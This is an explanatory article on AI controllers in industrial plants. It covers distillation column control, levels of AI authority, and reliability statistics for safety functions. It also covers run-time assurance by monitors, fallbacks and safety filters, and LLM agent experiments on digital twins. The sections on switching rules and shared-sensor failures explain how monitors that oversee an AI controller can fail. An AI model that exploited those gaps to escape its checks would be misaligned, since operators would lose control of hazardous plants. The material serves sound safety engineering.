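# Industrial AI and digital operators: AI systems that run plants and software

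## How plants are controlled, and what changes when AI takes part

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence used in running physical production or infrastructure, such as refineries, factories, power networks and waterworks. The term refers to where the AI is used, so it covers both a small statistical model that predicts when a pump will fail and a large language model (LLM) that reads alarm logs. Generative AI, by contrast, refers to a type of model that produces text, code or images, and most people encounter it in an office. A digital operator is an AI system with permission to change the state of a plant or live software, whereas an advisory system leaves the change to a person.

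Plants automated most of their routine adjustments long before anyone proposed digital operators. Engineers call the equipment that does this operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. The definition covers building automation and transport as well as factories.

### One column, from the valve up

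A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Lipták, in *Distillation Control & Optimization*, calls distillation the most frequently used separation process and puts its share of US industrial energy use at about 8%. One example is Siemens' *PCS 7 Unit Template "Distillation Column"* (2015), a ready-made control program for a column that separates isopropanol from butanol, which boils at a higher temperature. The mixture enters partway up the column. At the bottom, steam heats a reboiler that turns liquid into vapour. The vapour rises past liquid running down, so isopropanol gathers at the top and butanol at the bottom. A water-cooled condenser turns the top vapour back into liquid. Part of this liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column.

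The owner cares about purity, but the column has no direct measurement of it. According to Siemens, most plants do without online analysers because they are complex, and use temperature instead. At a fixed pressure, a mixture's boiling temperature depends on its composition, so a controller that holds one temperature near the top and another near the bottom keeps the purity of both products roughly constant. Each sensor has to sit where the temperature responds clearly to changes in composition. Lipták recommends a location where a 1% change in steam or reflux moves the reading by at least 0.1 to 0.5 °C.

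The simplest piece of control is a loop around one valve. A meter measures the steam flow, a controller compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint), and the controller opens or closes the steam valve to shrink the difference. Nearly all such loops use the PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

valve signal = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the setpoint minus the measurement. The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. The rule runs in a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a distributed control system (DCS). A PLC is a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, executes a fixed program and writes its outputs. A DCS connects many loops to the operators' screens. The Siemens column has six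 PID loops, which control feed flow, steam flow, reflux flow, pressure at the top (by adjusting the cooling water) and two liquid levels.

Six separate loops are not enough to control the column, because its variables affect one another. Emerson's *Distillation Column Control Basics* (2014) explains that more reflux changes the composition quickly at the top and slowly at the bottom. The bottom responds slowly because the liquid has to spill over each tray in turn. Lipták approximates a 30-tray column as 30 delays in a row. He measures the interference between two loops by their relative gain, which is the response of a variable to its own valve while the other loop is in manual, divided by the same response while the other loop is in automatic. A value of 1 means no interference, and he rejects pairings with values below 0.5 or above 10. Five valves can be matched to five measurements in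 120 ways.

Model predictive control (MPC) handles the interacting variables together. It dates from the 1970s, according to the automation society ISA (2016). At each step the controller uses a model of the column to predict the two temperatures for various sequences of future moves, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ (predicted temperature − setpoint)² + λ · Σ (change in steam or reflux)²

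The controller searches for moves within stated limits, such as the most steam the reboiler can take, and λ sets how strongly it avoids abrupt moves. It carries out only the first move, then measures again and repeats the whole calculation. In the Siemens design, the MPC's two outputs become the setpoints of the steam and reflux loops, and PID controllers adjust the valves to meet them. The operator chooses the setpoints for pressure and for the two levels, watches the screens, answers alarms, and can switch a loop to manual control. The operator also has to cope with disturbances that no sensor records, such as the concentration of the incoming mixture in the Siemens example.

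Ordinary control can fail, and distillation columns hold a lot of energy. Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, simulated the loss of cooling water on two existing columns at a Malaysian refinery. The first, C-1, normally runs at no more than 18.3 bar above atmospheric pressure. Once its condenser stops condensing, the pressure climbs to 20.5 bar in about 7 minutes, at which point an alarm sounds and an automatic trip cuts the steam. The pressure keeps rising because two other reboilers still draw heat from a neighbouring unit, and at about 9 minutes it reaches 21.3 bar and five relief valves open. Operators therefore have two minutes after the alarm to isolate the column before the valves open, and only one minute on the second column. Ten minutes is a comfortable response time according to an industry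 benchmark cited in the paper.

For emergencies of this kind, many plants add a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. As the textbook chapter *Safety instrumented functions and systems* describes, it has its own sensors, its own logic and often its own shutoff valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it. The consultancy Kenexis argues in *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column* that well-designed distillation columns almost never have one for overpressure, because mechanical safeguards already protect them. A relief valve, for example, works without a computer, so software cannot keep it from opening.

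### Where AI sits in the hierarchy

Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, a 1990s reference scheme that ranks systems by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, used the model to map where AI appears. The table lists the entries from their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) beside the parts of the column.

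| Purdue level | On the column | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Thermometers, flow meters, valves | Source of training data |
| 1, local controllers | PID loops | Small pre-trained models in some modern PLCs, for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Operator screens, often MPC | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
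| 3, site-wide supervision | Stored process history, production scheduling | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Orders, costs, planning | LLMs and agents for workflow, analysis of plant and office data together |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. CISA's table includes both established and potential uses and does not count installations, so it is informed opinion about what is typical. Nearly all the uses it lists below level 4 involve detecting, predicting or recommending, and only the small models at level 1 come close to acting.

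*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) similarly reports that in PLC-based plants, AI mostly helps engineers select, program and commission equipment, or supports decisions. The paper argues for a new architecture with AI at its core, so it may understate what AI already does, but the trade publication TechTarget also finds that industrial agents currently do more coordinating than controlling.

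A system's Purdue level indicates how close it is to the equipment but not how much it is allowed to do. For example, a forecasting model at level 3 that feeds a setpoint has more control over the column than a model inside a PLC that only raises a flag.

### Four kinds of system

A predictive model estimates a quantity from measurements. On the column, it might use temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate the butanol content of the top product, which no instrument measures. An Emerson product brochure advertises this arrangement, with two neural networks that predict product compositions alongside an MPC that can adjust up to four variables. The predictive model changes nothing by itself, but once the MPC treats the estimate as the quantity to control, an error in the estimate moves the steam valve just as a broken thermometer would.

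A reinforcement learning (RL) controller takes in much the same measurements and outputs actions, either setpoints or valve positions. Its designers train it, usually on a simulated column, by rewarding it for results such as pure product at low steam use. It learns a rule that maps measurements to actions. The difference from MPC matters for safety because an engineer can inspect an MPC's explicit model and limits. An RL controller's behaviour depends on what it learned from its simulator and reward, and it reliably stays within a limit only if someone builds that limit in separately.

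An LLM agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. Unlike the other kinds, it can read shift logs, manuals, maintenance tickets and an operator's typed questions. Its tools determine what it can change. Read-only access to the plant's history lets it answer questions about last night's pressure swing, but it needs a tool that writes to the DCS to alter the reflux setpoint. TechTarget describes current industrial agents as using maintenance, inventory and technician records to route work and recommend repairs, so they can work across much of a company's software but have very little control over its machinery.

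A code generator does its work before the plant runs. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), for example, LLMs start from a mathematical model of a process and write code that puts the model into standard form, decides which valve should control which measurement, builds the controller, assembles a closed-loop simulation and prepares the tuning. An engineer would then install ordinary control code, which runs without the language model. Engineers can therefore test that code as they would any other. They need to because, unlike a bad setpoint, which lasts until someone corrects it, a bad line in a control program may have no effect for years, until a particular condition triggers it.

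### Steps of authority

Any of these systems can have more or less freedom to act, and the column makes the differences concrete.

At the first step, the system forecasts that the bottom temperature will drift below target within the hour at present settings, and the operator can ignore the forecast. At the second step, it recommends a setpoint, perhaps 2% more steam. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), a platform for climate control in indoor farming, has working versions of both. Its lowest level raises alerts and takes no action. The next gives a specific correction with a confidence score and the number of similar past cycles behind it, and the grower can accept, dismiss or schedule the correction, or ask for an explanation. Waiting for approval slows control. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, estimates that a loop with a person approving every cycle runs on a scale of hours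 to days.

In the third step, the AI writes the steam and reflux setpoints itself, without that approval, but within limits that engineers have fixed beforehand. For example, it may not move a setpoint more than 5% from a value the operator chose, or faster than 1% a minute. These limits belong in the control system, outside the AI, so that the control system can clip an extreme output whatever caused it. Limits on individual setpoints can still allow a bad combination, such as steam at its upper limit and reflux at its lower limit, which can send butanol over the top of the column.

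Letting an AI system handle abnormal situations gives it much more authority. If C-1 loses its cooling water, a system at the third step would normally hand control back to the operator, whereas one at the fourth would cut the heat and isolate the column. The best argument for letting a machine do this is that two minutes is very little time for a person. But a fixed trip already cuts the steam at 20.5 bar without any AI. An AI system is worth using here only where the right response depends on circumstances that a fixed rule cannot capture, and those circumstances also have the fewest past examples to learn from. CISA adds that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

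At the fifth step, the column runs unattended. The system starts it up, changes products, shuts it down and decides when to call for help. Some of this automation already exists. The Siemens template, for example, includes a fixed sequence that brings the column up to its operating point. At the fifth step, the system also has to decide what to do when no sequence fits and nobody is watching.

A system becomes a digital operator at the third step, where a person no longer approves each action. The same boundary applies to live software. An agent that proposes changes to a company's database is an adviser until it also executes them, which makes it a digital operator. The boundary is less clear in a mode that *A-CPES* calls approval closure, where a person samples the work at checkpoints minutes to hours apart. If a human operator approves a plan of forty setpoint moves and the system may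 revise the later ones as it goes, the person is no longer approving each action, so the system is a digital operator.

MPC also falls within this boundary, since it has written setpoints without approval for decades. Whether it is a digital operator depends on whether it counts as AI. CISA's definition of AI is broad enough to cover even simple PLC logic, although its guide concentrates on machine learning and LLMs. Most people who speak of digital operators mean a trained system. For them, the new element at the third step is that the controller's behaviour comes from training, since refineries already used controllers that act without approval.

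Usage also varies. Software vendors speak of a "digital co-worker", a phrase TechTarget calls hype but useful shorthand and applies to agents that update records and route work orders. Many of those agents would sit at the second step. Numbered scales differ too, so a claim of "level 3 autonomy" is unclear unless it names the scale. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) uses a five-level US scheme for unmanned vehicles and other systems, and puts PID loop configurations at level 1. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026), also about particle accelerators, lists automatic feedback loops under level 3, where the machine maintains its own performance in stable conditions and needs an operator only when goals or boundary conditions change.

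### The plant and the office

Someone who has used a chatbot at work has some feel for generative AI, and much of that feel misleads in a plant.

A PID loop needs an answer every cycle, so an AI system that misses the cycle has failed even if its answer is right. CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT), and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. A supervisory system that adjusts the setpoints of a slow column every few minutes has more time to compute. LLMs are therefore too slow to control valves directly, but their speed doesn't rule them out for supervision.

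When AI helps run a plant, engineers tend to notice the loss of repeatability first. LLM designers usually build in randomness, as CISA notes, so the same question can get different answers. This is harmless and even welcome in an email, but after a column upset, an investigator wants to replay the inputs and see the same decision. The problem is mostly confined to LLM agents. A predictive model or an RL controller with frozen parameters can ordinarily return the same output for the same input, and so can code that an LLM has already written.

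The training data also differ. A general language model learned from an enormous body of text and serves millions of offices without retraining. A column's data belong to its owner, often sit in old or proprietary systems, and describe only that column. The two columns that Mukharror and colleagues simulated stand in the same refinery and have similar reboilers, yet the second gave operators about half as much time to respond, probably because its feed contains some vapour and its reflux follows the level in a drum. A model trained on one would misjudge how long operators have to respond on the other. Even for a single column, there are few records of emergencies, where data are most needed, because operators work to avoid them. A new feedstock or a fouled condenser also changes how the plant behaves, which makes the model less accurate. Engineers call this model drift.

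Mistakes in running a plant are harder to undo than a bad draft, which can be thrown away. A bad setpoint can be reversed, but the column needs time to recover, the impure product is already in the tank, and gas released through a relief valve cannot be retrieved. The difference is one of degree, because office work also includes irreversible actions, such as paying an invoice. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5 for AI agents in small and medium-sized companies. It recommends levels 2 to 4 for most of them and keeps people involved for approvals and exceptions. Its simple starting point in finance is extracting data from invoices, several steps before payment.

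The largest difference is that people demand much more proof before using AI in a plant than in an office, where they can try a writing assistant for a few days and drop it. CISA advises plants to test AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems that include real control hardware, and only then in production. Safety functions must also meet numerical reliability targets, and CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. TechTarget reports that a 2026 interview-based study found verification, unrepeatable outputs and qualification standards still keep many industrial firms from putting agents into production.

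Industrial and generative AI can overlap. An LLM agent that reads alarms and proposes reflux changes in the column's control room is both. It has the randomness and general training of an office tool, but it works under a refinery's deadlines and its errors can have a refinery's consequences. The usual defence is to keep the language model on the business network, where it works on exported copies of plant data. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant and leave no standing path back in, but an agent that writes setpoints needs such a path.

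## What reliability theory demands of an AI controller

### Safety integrity levels

The numerical targets for safety functions come from the discipline of functional safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, defines it as the safety that active electrical, electronic or programmable systems achieve when they respond to a hazardous situation. On the distillation column, functional safety includes the trip that cuts the steam at 20.5 bar, but not the thickness of the vessel wall or the evacuation plan, although both protect people.

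Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission matter most for plants. Manufacturers use IEC 61508, which covers all industries, to develop and certify safety equipment. Plant owners and their engineering contractors use IEC 61511, written for the process industry, to build that equipment into a working safety system. Under both standards, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk the function has to remove, and each level permits a range of failure rates.

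| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A low-demand function is needed less than once a year on average, as with most emergency trips, and a high-demand function is needed once a year or more. A continuous function runs all the time as part of normal operation, as in much railway signalling. One dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, is about one every 114 years.

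How an AI controller is classified depends on whether a separate safety system backs it up. If one does, the controller is ordinary control equipment and matters mainly because its mistakes trigger the safety system. If none does, the plant is safe only while the controller works correctly, so the controller is itself a safety function and the continuous column applies.

The bands suit hardware better than software. Hardware wears out, and maintenance records show how often. A software fault is present from the first day but causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. A SIL therefore also dictates how strictly engineers must design, test and document the software. IEC 61508 recommends development methods but never requires anyone to demonstrate the software's reliability, according to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). Littlewood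 and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what following those methods proves. The link between development methods and reliability is even less clear for a trained model, because nobody wrote its rules and a reviewer cannot read them the way they would read a program.

When PLCs arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that software belonged in safety systems. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was harder to understand than relays, its faults stayed hidden for longer, it was easier to alter, and it had no accepted method of development. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, helped address these concerns, and PLCs are now routine in safety systems. This precedent is encouraging for AI only up to a point, because the standard relied partly on prescribing how people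 write programs. Standards bodies have only recently begun to address AI in safety functions.

### What failure-free hours prove

If development methods can't establish a controller's reliability, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that probability applies to software because its inputs arrive unpredictably, even though the program is either right or wrong for any given input. The same is true of a neural network with frozen parameters. Its failure rate is the rate at which the plant produces situations that the network handles badly, so it depends on both the network and the plant.

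Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million per hour takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one unit. For 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood give 4.6 million hours, or 525 years. A single failure in n hours of operation raises the 95% upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n. The same arithmetic applies to functions that act on demand. Showing less than one failure in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 demands without a failure, and an emergency trip may have fewer than one real demand a year.

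For aircraft systems with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculate that even 10,000 copies on test would run for 114 years before the first expected failure. Plant requirements are usually much less strict. A vendor with 342 identical units in the field could in principle collect 3 million hours in a year, so getting enough hours may be feasible at the lower SILs, but the assumptions behind the formula are harder to meet.

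The software has to stay unchanged. Retraining produces a new controller, and the old one's record counts for it only as far as someone can show that the change did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only another long failure-free run restores confidence. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, warn that providers may alter a cloud-hosted language model without notice, and advise plants to use a fixed version and log it with every decision.

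Test conditions also have to represent future use. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, not just a similar one. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating history contains no such combination and shows no failures. A new user whose equipment occasionally produces that combination gets regular failures, although every other input matches the history. The same problem arises with a column whenever its feedstock changes.

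The record must also include every failure, even those that another fault masks. Each run must be independent of earlier runs, which rules out software that carries hidden memory from run to run. An LLM agent that keeps notes between shifts breaks this condition. Random sampling of its answers is a smaller problem than it looks, because the bound only requires that the chance of failure stay constant and the draws be independent.

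Developers can miss some of their own software's dependencies. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had deliberately tried to avoid using GPS in a program and assured assessors that it didn't use it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Statisticians of a Bayesian bent ask a more practical question: after a clean trial, what are the odds that the good run continues? In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini show that for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

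t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A year without failure thus gives even odds of another such year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. Someone with good prior reasons for confidence may expect better, but that expectation rests mostly on those reasons rather than on the year's record. For example, an observer who believes in a median life of a million hours after a test of only a thousand must more or less have believed in it beforehand.

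A good track record supplies only some of that prior. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, then by the same reasoning its expected chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful installations therefore give the eleventh an expected 92% chance of success, provided that its plant resembles the others. Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures surface first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, raising the mean time to failure by a factor of 3.7 took about 12 times as much total testing.

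Simulation can test a controller much faster than real time, especially a slow one. A system that adjusts setpoints every five minutes makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, one computer can test them all in six weeks. An LLM that needs ten seconds per decision would take 11 years, or six weeks on 100 machines. Butler and Finelli recognized that this could work for slow systems but cautioned that slow programs usually take longer to run, and that something has to judge whether each answer is right. By 2011 computers had become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that the concern had shifted from running enough tests to trusting the test equipment and the judge. Simulation also establishes the failure rate only for the simulated column, and the real column may produce upsets that nobody thought to simulate.

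*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, even though another part says it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 advice is more useful. They suggest arranging the plant so that no complex software has to be that reliable. They cite a UK nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems, so any further protection has to come from separate equipment.

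### Two layers and a shared sensor

Separate equipment helps because the probabilities multiply. If a controller causes D dangerous demands a year, and the safety system behind it fails with probability P when called on, then

accidents per year = D × P

Suppose an AI system sets the column's steam and reflux, and once in ten years it drives the pressure up to the trip point. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. With the same safety system, a controller that causes a dangerous demand every year raises the rate to 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years.

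To get back to 0.001, the owner would need a trip ten times as reliable, which means moving from the most reliable end of the SIL 1 band to the most reliable end of SIL 2. At one demand a year the trip also leaves the low-demand category, so it would be assessed under the standard by dangerous failures per hour. A controller that causes more demands can therefore invalidate a safety case completed years earlier. Conversely, a controller that steadied the column and halved the number of demands would halve the accident rate.

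This makes the requirement on the AI controller far milder than any in the aircraft literature, but it is still not easy to show that a controller meets it. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence in fewer than 0.1 dangerous demands a year takes 30 years without a dangerous demand on one column, or one such year on each of 30 columns similar enough to pool. One year without a dangerous demand on a single column shows only that the rate is below 3 a year. With the same trip, there could still be up to 0.03 accidents a year, 30 times the figure in the example.

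Multiplication also requires the two layers to fail independently. Suppose the controller and the trip read the same pressure transmitter, and the controller holds pressure by adjusting the cooling water. The transmitter sticks at a reading slightly below the setpoint. The controller cuts the cooling to bring the pressure up, and keeps cutting, because the reading never moves. The real pressure climbs past 20.5 bar and the trip does nothing, since its reading is normal too. The formula needs another term:

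accidents per year = D × P + C

C is the rate of failures that defeat both layers at once. If the transmitter sticks in this way once in 50 years and nobody notices in time, C is 0.02 a year. The total is then 0.021 accidents a year, 21 times the original estimate. Almost all of that comes from one instrument, so better trip logic or a better AI model would barely reduce it.

A separate transmitter for the trip removes most of this, which is one reason safety instrumented systems have their own sensors. But two transmitters on the same blocked pipe will be wrong together. A relief valve is less vulnerable to this problem because it responds to the pressure itself. An operator could in theory provide another layer of protection, but the two minutes between alarm and relief on column C-1 are hardly enough to rely on one.

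Layers of software share causes of failure in a subtler way. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard, so when one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. By the same reasoning, a second language model that checks the first is likely to catch fewer errors than its own error rate suggests, particularly if the two were trained on similar text.

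Ordinary testing also cannot rule out rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Anyone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate the system to be several hundred times more reliable than it is.

### Handing over in time

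Because nobody can prove much about the AI controller, run-time assurance requires proof about the simpler equipment around it instead. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, the untrusted controller runs the plant most of the time, with a trusted fallback such as a set of PID loops with conservative settings. A monitor tracks the plant, and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over. Engineers have to show that the monitor, the rule and the fallback work, which they have a chance of doing because all three can be small and fixed.

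The difficulty lies in the switching rule. It is tempting to let the AI carry on as long as the pressure is within limits, but by the time the pressure reaches the limit it may be too late. The rule has to ask whether the fallback could still rescue the plant if the AI kept control until the next check. For the column, the AI may continue only while

p + r × (c + f) < 21.3 bar

where p is the pressure now, r is the fastest rate at which it could rise, c is the time between checks and f is the time the fallback needs to stop the rise. The relief valves on C-1 open at 21.3 bar, and in the simulated loss of cooling the pressure rose by about 0.4 bar a minute just before that. Assume for illustration that the monitor checks every minute and the fallback needs three. The AI must then hand over at 19.7 bar. A monitor that waited for the existing alarm at 20.5 would look sensible on paper, yet even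 if it acted at once, the pressure would reach 21.7 and the valves would open.

If the pressure could rise twice as fast, the handover point would drop to 18.1 bar, below the 18.3 bar at which the column may normally run, and the monitor would interrupt ordinary operation. The designer would then have to make the fallback faster, check more often, or keep the AI out of that part of the operating range.

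A fallback can also fail because the plant has lost something the fallback depends on. PID loops that hold pressure with cooling water can't do so when the water is gone. Cutting the steam is a better fallback, but it isn't enough on C-1 because the two other reboilers still supply heat. Run-time assurance protects a plant against a bad controller, but it protects against failures in the plant itself only if the designers chose the fallback with those failures in mind.

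Language models also add delay. In the scheme that Vyas and colleagues propose, an LLM suggests a recovery action and a separate validator checks it. If the validator rejects the action, the LLM tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If all of them are rejected, an engineered fallback takes over. If each attempt took 30 seconds, five attempts would take two and a half minutes, longer than the two minutes that C-1 allows between alarm and relief. The scheme therefore needs a time limit as well as a limit on attempts, and the switching rule should include the time for all permitted attempts alongside c and f.

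### Limits and filters on single actions

Switching to a fallback is drastic, and designers can often avoid it by restricting each action. The fixed setpoint limits that define the third step of authority are the crudest restriction. They are easy to implement and test, but they stay the same whatever the state of the column. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature setpoint that is within its permitted range but cannot be reached because the cooling is already at full capacity.

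A safety filter uses a model of the plant to correct the AI's choice. It looks for the action closest to the one the AI proposed that still keeps the plant safe:

minimise (action − AI's action)², subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

Here h measures the remaining safety margin, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of it that one step may use up. Suppose h is the distance to a limit of 21.3 bar and γ is 0.1. At 18.3 bar the margin is 3 bar, so the next step may raise the pressure by at most 0.3 bar. At 20.3 bar the maximum increase is 0.1 bar. The AI is almost unrestricted far from the limit, and the restriction tightens gradually as the pressure approaches it.

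The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts the next pressure and on the filter's pressure reading, which can stick like any other. There may also be no action that satisfies the condition. After a loss of cooling, for example, every available action might let the pressure rise too fast, and the plant would then need its fallback. So a filter reduces how often the fallback has to act but cannot replace it.

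### Errors over many steps

An LLM agent that brings a column back from an upset may take dozens of steps: read the alarms, find the procedure, choose a valve, set it, check the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the job, the probability of completing 100 steps correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Critics of agents often cite this figure, and the arithmetic is correct. To have a 99% chance of completing the whole job successfully, the agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

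The figure is a poor forecast, though, because it holds only if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. If a check catches 90% of wrong steps before they take effect, and the agent tries again each time, about one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the chance of completing all 100 correctly rises to about 90%.

That reply also assumes independence. If half of the agent's errors come from a mistake in the plant's documentation, and the check relies on the same document, the check will miss those errors and the chance of success falls to about 58%. Clustered errors can also make the simple formula too pessimistic. If an agent makes all its mistakes in the 1% of jobs where it has misunderstood the situation, it completes the other 99% without error. The average accuracy per step is compatible with either case, so it is of little use for predicting success on a long job unless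 someone has also measured how the errors cluster.

Control loops also differ from chains of steps in that small errors need not accumulate. The effect of a slightly wrong setpoint shows up in the next measurement, and the controller can correct it five minutes later. Both correction and retrying work only if the plant can still return to its earlier state. If an agent's third step opens a relief valve, a check on its hundredth step can't undo the release.

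## Simulation experiments with AI controllers

Researchers can always restart a simulated plant from an earlier state, so an AI controller can make hundreds of mistakes there without doing harm, and researchers can count them. One laboratory at Imperial College London, with funding from the control-systems company ABB, has run several of the most detailed experiments with LLM agents.

### Finding a route and holding a temperature

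Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, gave LLM agents two different tasks. The first is to plan a recovery from a fault using a finite state machine, a list of the modes a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. The agent receives the list, a faulty starting mode and a normal mode to reach, and has to name a sequence of permitted moves from one to the other. A program checks each move against the list. If a move is not allowed, the agent tries again, up to five times.

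The researchers generated 20 random machines at each of ten sizes, from 4 modes to 25. Averaged over all sizes, the results were:

| Model | Valid route at first attempt | Valid route within five retries | Average time, largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 4.3 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% | 3.0 s |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 53% | 61% | 36.9 s |

Retries helped least on the largest machines, where they were most needed. Llama found a valid route there 25% of the time at first and 30% after retries, and it often repeated routes that the prompt had ruled out. The task also makes the approach look slightly more useful than it is, since a textbook search algorithm finds the shortest route through any such list almost instantly and without error. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can follow explicit rules. A plant would need an LLM for this only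 if the rules were scattered through manuals and fault descriptions that no one had turned into a list.

The second job has a proper baseline, a PID controller. The agent and the PID controller each have to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target. The heaters stand apart, and a fan cools one of them. The agent proposes a power for each heater, to apply for 30 seconds. The researchers ran both controllers on the real heaters and on a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular piece of equipment.

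In the twin, the PID controller's average error was 0.21 degrees and GPT-3.5's was 0.62. The newer GPT-4o did worse, at 0.82, and Llama 3.2 did worse still, at 1.88. On the real heaters, the error was 0.76 for PID and 1.03 for GPT-3.5. The paper's abstract describes the LLM's performance as similar to PID's, which is generous because GPT-3.5's error was about three times as large in the twin and about a third larger on the hardware.

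Some of the models' calculations got the physics wrong. In one calculation the model left out heat losses, and in another it split the power equally between the heaters although one was already hotter. When asked to predict a temperature 30 seconds ahead, a model gave 309.5 K, but the heat equation gives 306.2 K.

The agent was also slow. A decision on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, but each setting was supposed to last only 30. The heaters kept running at the old power while the agent decided, so the temperatures no longer matched what it had assumed, which caused more retries. In the twin, where the researchers paused the process during each decision, the average fell to 12 seconds. A PID loop has neither problem, and later studies use one to control the valves while the LLM chooses its setpoints.

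### One recovery, step by step

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) connected LLM agents to a digital twin of a small mixing unit, and the agents dealt with a clogged pipe after a few retries. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026), by the same group, extended the idea to more faults and a second process, a continuous stirred-tank reactor (CSTR). A CSTR is a vessel with a steady flow in and out, and control researchers use it as a standard test problem. In this one, the reaction releases heat, a cooling jacket removes it, and three PID loops control the feed flow, liquid level and temperature. One of the faults is fouling, which gradually reduces the jacket's ability to carry heat away.

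A monitoring program with no language model detects faults by comparing temperatures, flows and valve positions with the ranges it recorded during fault-free running. As the jacket fouls, the cooling valve moves slowly towards fully open while the temperature keeps rising. The program flags the symptom and gives the agent a description of the fault, so the agent does not have to diagnose it, which is one of the hardest parts of an operator's job.

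The agent then needs information about what it can change. The plant's documents are stored in a knowledge graph, a database that records which sensors, valves and controllers belong to which vessel, along with operating limits and the equations that link them. A prepared query retrieves the part about the reactor and adds it to the prompt. In their tutorial on the method, Vyas and colleagues say that building this graph takes the most effort when installing such a system at a new plant, since someone has to collect the diagrams, interlock lists and fault catalogues and check how they fit together.

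One LLM call then selects the target operating state, and another proposes setpoints for temperature, level and feed flow. The cooling valve is already fully open, so asking for more cooling would not help. A workable proposal cuts the feed so that the reaction produces less heat, although this also lowers output.

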